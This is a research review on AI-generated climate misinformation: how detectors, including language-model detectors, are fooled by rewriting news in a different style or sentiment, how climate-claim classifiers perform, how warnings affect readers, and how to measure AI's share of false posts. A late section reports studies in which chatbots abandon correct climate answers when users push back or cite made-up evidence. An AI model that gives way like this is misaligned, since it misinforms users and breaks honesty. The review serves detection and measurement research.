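Changing an article's style can fool a detector that relies on style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a language model rewrite false news in the style of CNN and true news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The rewriting lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38 points out of 100. The researchers also developed SheepDog, a detector that trains on several neutral and sensational versions of each article so that it learns to classify them all the same way.

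In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) asked a language model to make news articles positive, negative or neutral without altering any facts, then tested detectors on the rewritten articles. This changed mainly the sentiment, whereas imitating a newspaper changes many features at once.

The first test gave false news a positive tone and true news a negative one. On political news, the F1 of a RoBERTa detector fell from 81 to 60. SheepDog, which was trained on different styles, did better, but its F1 still fell from 90 to 78.

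They then compared all three kinds of sentiment, using Llama 3.1 as the detector. The model had correctly flagged 267 false celebrity news items in their original form. This table shows how many of them it classified as real after they were rewritten.

| New sentiment | Accepted as real | Share of the 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 10% |
| Negative | 34 | 13% |
| Neutral | 128 | 48% |

Misinformation was by far the hardest to detect when it was worded neutrally. A language model had rewritten all three versions, so AI wording alone can't explain the difference. The detection model was also less likely to misclassify true news as false when the wording was neutral. It seems to have associated a neutral tone with truth and an emotional tone with falsehood.

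The method depends on the facts staying the same. An expert compared 30 rewritten political articles with their originals and found no changed facts in the ten neutral rewrites. The negative rewrites were less faithful, often because the model had altered quotations to make them sound worse.

In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) found that detectors had more trouble with AI-paraphrased fake news than with the human originals. They used LIME, a method that estimates which words influenced a program's decision, and concluded that a shift in sentiment might explain some of the failures.

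If AI falsehoods are more emotional than human ones, detectors with this bias should catch them more easily, so emotion can't be the general reason why some detectors miss AI text. Similarly, readers in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues believed false headlines less when the wording was more emotional. People and programs may not judge text in the same way, but neither result supports the idea that emotion makes a falsehood convincing.

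Training can reduce the bias. Tahmasebi and colleagues developed AdSent, a detector trained on neutral versions of news articles. It converts each new article to a neutral version before classifying it. On neutral versions of political news, AdSent reached an F1 of 88, compared with 83 for SheepDog and 59 for Llama 3.1 without this training. The political test set had only 90 articles, so AdSent's lead over SheepDog is uncertain.

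### Newer models and partly false stories

Many of these detectors are small or old. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested more advanced models on fake news that AI had generated using several strategies. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did noticeably better than older models such as GPT-4o, and both were more accurate when they reasoned for longer. These two models are a generation behind those that Desai and colleagues tested on authorship, so even these results may understate what current software can do.

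Stories that distort only part of the truth remained harder to detect than complete fabrications. *Many Ways to Be Fake* suggests that earlier studies may have reported high accuracy because their test sets consisted mostly of invented stories. Thirteen of the texts that the COVID-19 classifier missed also mixed fact and falsehood.

This matters for climate, where some posts, like the one about a cold morning, mislead without stating anything false. Added detail could make them harder to catch, because each correct figure makes a program more likely to accept the text.

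### Classifiers for climate claims

Climate researchers often use software for a different task, sorting claims by type. Science News reported that such software needs expert training, apparently based on *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight* (Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 16 language models on 2,904 paragraphs from contrarian websites. Experts had already assigned each paragraph to one of the five CARDS categories or marked it as containing no such claim.

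The researchers gave the models instructions based on the experts' coding manual. They also trained GPT-3.5 further on 23,436 labelled paragraphs, which cost about $107. They compared these models with the original CARDS program, which had been trained on the same collection. The scores are averages across categories, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
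|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with expert-labelled training | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Original CARDS program | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 without that training | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, the best open model | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The expert labels raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.53 to 0.84. GPT-4o found slightly more of the claims than the trained model did, but raised more false alarms.

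The comparison between open and proprietary models is less informative. The open ones had at most nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because the researchers could use only models that ran on Google's Colab service. When a model gave an unusable answer, they replaced it with a random label, which would usually be wrong. Google's Gemini is proprietary, although Science News says it lagged behind proprietary models. It scored below OpenAI's GPT-4 models and far above every open model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking reveals little about current ones.

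Allaham and colleagues then tested the trained GPT-3.5 on 914 paragraphs from articles that had circulated on social media in 2022. The articles came from websites with low credibility ratings or a strong right-wing bias. Two climate communication experts labelled the same paragraphs. The model's labels matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' labels matched each other (0.89 in both cases, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the original CARDS program scored 0.66.

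The trained model was weakest on claims that climate change isn't bad. It tended to label statements about the effects on animals and plants as contrarian even when they weren't, perhaps because its training text on that subject was mostly contrarian. Only eight paragraphs belonged to this category, so the model's score there is very uncertain. The experts also noticed many false claims about human health, for which the classification had no label. Because the articles all came from dubious sources, the test doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag good journalism.

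*Hierarchical machine learning models can identify stimuli of climate change misinformation* (Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that first decides whether a tweet about climate is misleading and then sorts the misleading ones into categories. A co-author reports in Skeptical Science's *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X* that about 40% of the climate misinformation the classifier found in 2022 consisted of personal attacks and 20% of conspiracy theories. An insult aimed at a climate scientist may fit a category without making a factual claim that can be checked.

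None of these tests measures how well climate classifiers handle AI-written misinformation. The main test by Allaham and colleagues uses paragraphs from 1998 to 2020 and the second uses paragraphs from 2022, and the researchers don't describe any as synthetic. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) does use AI-written climate falsehoods, but as search queries. A language model writes a short example of a CARDS claim, and the system looks for real texts that resemble it.

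AI wording might cause fewer problems here than in fact-checking, because "the planet isn't warming" belongs in the same category whether the tone is calm or furious. But GPT-3 often added qualifications and other points of view, and a classifier might label a post that mentions both sides as making no contrarian claim. If it missed more AI texts than human ones, any estimate of how common the AI texts are would be too low.

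Researchers could test this by having a current model write neutral, emotional and more detailed versions of the 2,904 paragraphs, then checking whether the classifier's labels change. They would also need accurate climate texts written by the same model. Without those, they could repeat the mistake Su and colleagues found and build a program that treats AI writing itself as a sign of climate denial.

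### Warning readers about AI

Once software has identified AI writing, a platform could label it and leave readers to decide what to believe. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* mentions research in which such labels made AI arguments less persuasive. But Zhao and colleagues found that the labels also make readers rate accurate items lower.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested several kinds of warning with 1,223 people. Participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers produced the article by combining and editing two of ChatGPT's answers, as a propagandist might.

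In the first experiment, 603 Americans were split among six groups. One read an unrelated article about a radio host. Another read the economics article with a human author's name on it, and the other four read it with ChatGPT named as the author. Of those four groups, one saw no additional message and the others saw one of these:

- **Inoculation:** a passage before the article explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make things up.
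- **Disclaimer:** ChatGPT's own notice, after the article, that it can make mistakes.
- **Trust boost:** a passage before the article praising AI's access to knowledge and its safeguards.

Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information. The article influenced people's answers about economics, and naming ChatGPT instead of a person as the author made no significant difference. The inoculation lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The disclaimer and the trust boost had no significant effect on trust in AI or on the article's influence.

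People can evidently become more suspicious of AI in general and still accept the claims in a particular AI-generated article. However, each group had only about 100 people, so a comparison of two groups could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The article was also a biased argument about a disputed policy, and readers might react differently to an invented fact, such as a false claim about vaccines or the climate.

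Spearing and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Kreps and others, in which the effect of a disclaimer depended on politics. The disclaimer made Democrats find a story less credible only if it suited their views, whereas it made Republicans find a story less credible only if it didn't. A warning like this could therefore affect climate sceptics differently from people who accept the science.

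Correcting the content worked better. In the second experiment, a debunking after the article reduced its influence, while the inoculation alone again had no significant effect. Only the two together removed the influence entirely. However, someone has to write a separate debunking for each false claim, whereas a single warning about AI can accompany any number of texts.

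## Measuring how much AI-generated climate misinformation there is

Experiments on readers and tests of detectors don't reveal how much AI-generated climate misinformation people come across in ordinary life. To measure that, researchers have to answer four questions about the posts they study:

- Did a person, a language model or both write the text?
- Is it false or misleading?
- How many people saw it?
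- How many of them believed it?

Most published figures cover only one or two of these questions. The first is often the hardest to answer. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's switch to AI partly because its operators left the model's notes in published articles, but few posts contain such obvious evidence.

AI's share of climate misinformation depends on whether researchers count posts or views. Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 false climate posts and AI wrote the other 100. If each human post gets 2,000 views and each AI post gets 200, AI accounts for 10% of the false posts but only about 1% of the views.

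### Correcting for detector errors

Suppose fact-checkers have collected 10,000 false climate posts, and a program that recognises AI writing flags 500 of them, or 5%. Some of those 500 are really by people, and the program has missed some of the AI posts. For this kind of program, sensitivity is its recall for AI texts, and specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share is then

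flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the AI posts that the program catches, and the second is the human posts that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, this is

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

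AI wrote about 230 of the 10,000 posts, less than half of the 500 that the program flagged. The program correctly flagged 207 of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 293 of the 9,770 human posts. When AI posts are rare, even a small error rate among the human posts can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. This table keeps the flagged share at 5% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

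| Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.96 | 1.2% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.98 | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the estimate only from 2.3% to 3.0%.

Researchers therefore need to test the program on many human posts. If they measured the specificity of 0.97 on 500 human posts, the real value could easily be from about 0.955 to 0.985, which puts the true share between 0.6% and 4.0%. Running the program on a million more climate posts would not narrow that range.

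The best current detectors wrongly flag almost no long human-written documents as AI-generated, so correcting for their errors would hardly change an estimate for articles. Their error rates may be higher for posts of a sentence or two, and the correction needs the rates for the kind of text researchers are counting.

### When software finds the falsehoods

The calculation above assumes that fact-checkers found the false posts. If a misinformation detector finds them instead, and it misses AI falsehoods more often than human ones, AI's share of the detected posts will be too low even before anyone checks who wrote them.

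In a sample of 1,000 false posts, half of them written by AI, a misinformation detector with a recall of 0.60 for AI posts and 0.95 for human posts would find 300 AI posts and 475 human posts. AI would then appear to have written 39% of the false posts (300 of 775) instead of 50%. The detector would also underestimate the total amount of misinformation by 225 posts.

The recalls that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2023, 0.946 for AI and 0.996 for humans, would cause much less bias. The detector would find 473 AI posts and 498 human ones, for an AI share of 49%. A detector can also overestimate AI's share. Su and colleagues found that one detector had recalls of 0.999 for AI and 0.78 for humans on celebrity news, which would make AI's share look like 56%.

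Dividing each count by its own recall removes the bias. In the first example, 300 ÷ 0.60 and 475 ÷ 0.95 both give 500. But this requires knowing the recalls for climate posts and which detected posts AI wrote, so any errors in identifying the author need correcting too.

### Counts around COP30

The most widely repeated figure on climate disinformation in 2025 was about COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém, Brazil, that November. About 50 days before the conference, the Brazilian newsletter oiiclimate reported in *COP disinformation hits record high* that keywords related to COP30 had appeared 14,000 times alongside words such as "disaster", "joke", "catastrophe" and "failure", 267% more than in July. The Observatory for Information Integrity, which publishes the newsletter, did the count with Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups.

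The count covers posts in which certain words appear together, whether or not the posts are false. It would include a post saying that COP30 must prevent a climate catastrophe, or an environmentalist's prediction that the talks would fail. People also post more about a conference as it gets closer. If all posts about COP30 had increased by 267%, the proportion with negative words would not have changed.

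In under two months, and without any new data, the figure went from a count of words to a count of falsehoods and then of AI-generated falsehoods. CAAD's *Deny, Deceive, Delay* (2025) described it as a 267% increase in COP-related disinformation, with some 14,000 examples. DW's *Disinformation rife ahead of climate summit in Brazil* (2025) did the same. A news agency story, TerraDaily's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025), put the figure under a headline about AI. An entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets COP30 Climate Summit* (2025), stated that "AI-generated disinformation surged by 267%". The entry is labelled as having AI-generated text.

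The newsletter's other findings are more useful. Of 100 posts about COP30 from the previous month, 30 contained lies or other tactics listed in a guide to climate disinformation. If the 100 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The newsletter also gave figures for three misleading videos:

| Video | What was wrong | Reach | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
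| A woman walks to absurdly expensive lodgings for COP30 | Filmed in Tbilisi, Georgia | 1.9 million | 23,000 |
| A tourist shows vultures around a market in Belém | Two years old | 2 million | 18,000 |
| A reporter stands in floodwater in Belém | Made with AI | 460,000 | 5,600 |

Each of the real videos reached more than four times as many people as the AI one. The AI video's engagement per person reached was 1.2%, similar to the real videos' 1.2% and 0.9%. But the newsletter chose the three to illustrate different techniques, so they aren't evidence of how AI videos generally compare with miscaptioned real ones.

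During COP30, a researcher checked the 50 most-viewed posts about the conference every day. *Climate disinformation* (oiiclimate) reported that by 17 November, nine days of checks had found 171 posts containing disinformation, with an average reach of 300,000. The worst day was 11 November, when 46% of the top posts were misleading and had a combined reach of 17.9 million. Someone who sees five of the posts is counted five times in that total.

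This check is the most informative of the COP30 counts because it covered both whether posts were false and how widely they spread. It did not record whether people or AI had written the posts. It also cannot show what share of all COP30 posts were misleading, because the most popular posts may differ from the rest.

Many of the misleading posts warned of scandal, terrorism or corruption without giving evidence. Many also came from politicians and accounts with verification badges, which may already have had large audiences. Testing whether emotion helps falsehoods spread would therefore require comparing these posts with calmer ones from the same accounts.

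Data on the accounts that post climate misinformation do not measure how much of it is AI-generated. According to The Star's *Extreme weather misinformation 'putting lives at risk,' study warns* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that verified accounts were behind 88% of misleading posts about extreme weather on X, 73% on YouTube and 64% on Meta's platforms. Both verified and anonymous users can write their own posts or paste in text from ChatGPT.

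### Changes in 2026

Euronews' *From AI to greenlash* (July 2026) cited experts who said that climate disinformation was increasingly focused on criticizing green policies. It also reported a surge in AI-generated content showing natural disasters. These trends are separate, because the first is about what people argue and the second is about how they make pictures and videos.

CAAD's *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 10* (2025) describes an analysis of ten popular podcasts, most of them right-wing, which used a CARDS classifier and found that disinformation about climate solutions rose steadily between 2024 and 2025. But the analysis can't show whether AI wrote any of the material, because the podcasts are speech and the classifier only sorts claims by type.

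The trend could still make climate misinformation more credible, with or without AI, because attacks on solutions were the most believable kind in the Facebook experiment. A comparison of recent AI texts with older human-written texts would therefore have to match them by category.

The surge in disaster images has little bearing on emotional or detailed writing, and readers may respond differently to images than to text. AI World summarises three experiments by Eppler, with 2,580 people in total, in which highly realistic AI images of disasters made people more emotional but less trusting of the source. Trust fell most when people suspected or knew the images were artificial. A count that combines AI images with AI text would therefore mix two kinds of content that may affect credibility differently.

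AI text hardly appears in this field evidence. The exception, mentioned by TerraDaily, is a paper credited to the chatbot Grok 3 that attacked the climate models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Text may be scarce in the evidence because it is rare among AI-generated climate misinformation, or because fake flood imagery is easier to recognise than AI-generated text.

Old falsehoods also keep coming back, and reposting them doesn't require AI. CAAD's *A Summer of Extreme Lies* (2026) covers that summer's heatwaves and wildfires, when familiar false stories reached millions of users, according to the summary published by the Social Science Research Council.

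At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, monitoring groups again focused on individual claims. For example, *The COP31 failure, and how climate disinformation makes us numb* (2026), a weekly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), lists Donald Trump's false statement that solar panels "kill all the animals". No one appears to have published an estimate of what share of posts about either conference were written by AI.

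This table shows which of the four questions the main figures answer.

| Figure | AI authorship | Falsity | Reach | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 keyword matches (oiiclimate) | No | No | No | No |
| 30 misleading posts in 100 (oiiclimate) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 171 misleading posts among the most viewed (oiiclimate) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 88% from verified accounts (The Star) | No | Yes | No | No |
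| Claims in ten podcasts (CAAD) | No | Type of claim only | No | No |
| AI flood video (oiiclimate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The flood video comes closest to being fully measured, but it is only one video, and the angry comments about the conference don't show how many viewers believed the flood was real.

### What chatbots say when users object

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, by UNESCO and University College London, is the best-known AI study from COP31. It tested how accurately up to 33 models answered climate questions, not how much AI-generated climate misinformation there is. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. That fell to 71% to 77% when they had to judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim.

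On questions about how two climate policies would work together, the average accuracy was 33.8%. Kitson (2026) points out in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers checked the 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a simulator of climate and energy policy.

*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) describes a test in which researchers challenged 15 models on answers the models had got right. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered made-up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

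About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. CAAD's conference newsletter, *Big Tech "Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us"*, and Kitson both misreported this as eight in ten models. If a model starts with 90 correct answers out of 100 and ends with 57, it has lost 33, about 26 of them at the first objection. A user who objects once would therefore change roughly 26 answers in 100, not 80.

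Accuracy also varied by language. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that the researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A study that tests chatbots only in English could therefore underestimate how often people who use other languages receive wrong answers.

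Two other studies suggest that the drop of 31 to 35 points depends on the models and questions chosen. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in conversations where users begged, flattered or insisted, and found that newer models gave way less. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analysed 103,939 replies and found that the user's tactics mattered little compared with how hard the claim was for the model to check and whether its training specifically guarded against that kind of claim. Two models stopped giving way on difficult puzzles when they used their maximum amount of reasoning. Neither study was specifically about climate.

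None of this measures what circulates online. A false answer in a private chat becomes public misinformation only if the user passes it on:

false posts from pressured chatbots = climate conversations × share in which the user objects × share of those that end in a false answer × share of false answers that users post

The UNESCO study provides evidence only on the third factor. Its researchers objected every time and posted none of the answers. The study also doesn't cover people who ask a model directly to write climate denial, which requires no arguing with the model.

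AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers from their own records. Prokerala's *COP31* (2026) reports that a UN-backed initiative used the conference to call on these companies to assess how their systems affect the reliability of climate information and publish the results.

### A collection of human falsehoods

Comparing AI and human texts first requires climate falsehoods that people definitely wrote. *Blueprint of a smokescreen* describes a collection of 78 short statements that could provide them. Its researchers gathered 4.88 million tweets by public figures known for spreading climate disinformation. One researcher then read 20,000 of the tweets, half from before May 2022 and half from the weeks around COP27 in November 2022.

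The researcher marked 1,033 of the 20,000 tweets as either disinformation about climate science or arguments for delaying action. That is about 5%, even though the accounts belonged to known opponents of climate science or policy. The team kept the 78 that readers could understand without background knowledge, 38 about science and 40 about delay. They removed names, links, images and hashtags from these tweets.

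The newest tweets were posted ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote nearly all of the tweets. GPT-3 was already available, but there is little reason to think many of these public figures used it to write them.

Each of the 503 British participants rated ten statements, so each statement received about 64 ratings on average. On scales from 1 to 7, the statements averaged 3.0 for both trustworthiness and persuasiveness. Delay arguments scored 0.65 points higher for trustworthiness than claims about science. Participants also reported how worried and outraged each statement made them, but did not rate how emotional its wording was or how much detail it contained.

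A fair comparison would start by reducing each statement to its core claim. A language model and a group of people would then write from the same brief, with the same length limit, so that both had to supply their own names and figures. Readers would rate these texts alongside the originals. Checkers would have to confirm that each new text made the same claim as the original.

If every text received 64 ratings, comparing 78 AI versions with 78 human ones would take about 1,000 people rating ten texts each. By a rough calculation, a study of this size could detect an average difference of about 0.1 points out of 7 if AI had the same effect on every claim. If the effect varied, the difference would have to be slightly larger to be detected.

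People trusted statements they had seen before about 0.5 points more than new ones, which would give the originals an advantage over the new texts. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants which texts they had already seen.

A few statements in the collection, like some CARDS entries, are not plainly false, such as a call for an honest conversation about balancing climate policy with energy and food security. Researchers should analyse such statements separately from claims that a fact-checker can reject.

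The same tweets could help test AI-writing detectors on climate posts. Since people wrote nearly all of them, almost any tweet a detector flags would be a false positive. The 78 statements are too few, since they would leave a margin of error of nearly four percentage points around a specificity of 0.97. The full 1,033 would reduce it to about one point, which gives the range from 0.96 to 0.98 in the earlier table.

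### A protocol for measuring the problem

A study of what circulates could proceed in four steps:

1. Draw two random samples of climate posts from a named platform, language and period. In the first, every post has the same chance of selection, which gives AI's share of posts. In the second, a post's chance depends on its number of views, which gives AI's share of what people see. Sort both samples into text, images and video.
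2. Have two people judge separately whether each post is false or misleading and record its CARDS category. They shouldn't know what any AI detector says about it.
3. Run an AI-writing detector on the text and correct the results, using error rates measured on climate posts of similar length. Do this separately for true and false posts, because AI may be common in both.
4. Measure emotion, detail, credibility and reach separately.

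The last step matters most for the claim about emotion and detail, because one measurement can easily stand in for another.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What not to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Count emotional words and have coders rate the wording | How outraged readers feel, or whether the tone is positive or negative |
| Detail | Count names, places, dates, figures, sources and causes, with vague references such as "some experts" counted separately | The length of the text |
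| Credibility | Have readers rate the text alongside true posts, without seeing its likes | Likes, shares or guesses about who wrote it |
| Reach | Get the number of people who saw the post from the platform | The number of posts |

Readers in the fourth step should include enough climate sceptics to analyse separately. Comparing posts this way still can't show that emotion or detail makes a post more credible, but researchers could test this by using some of the false posts from the sample in an experiment with the four-version design.

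Detector errors also affect comparisons between AI and human posts. In the first example, only 207 of the 500 flagged posts, or 41%, were written by AI. Suppose emotional words make up 4.27% of AI posts and 3.06% of human ones, as in the COVID-19 texts, a gap of 1.21 percentage points. If the wrongly flagged posts are typical human posts, the gap between flagged and unflagged posts would be about 0.5 points.

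A stricter detector setting would help, even if it missed more AI-written posts. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.999, the detector would flag about 148 posts, 138 of them written by AI. That total would be too low to use as a count of AI-written posts without correction, but 93% of the flagged posts would be AI-written, so their wording would be much closer to that of AI-written posts as a whole.
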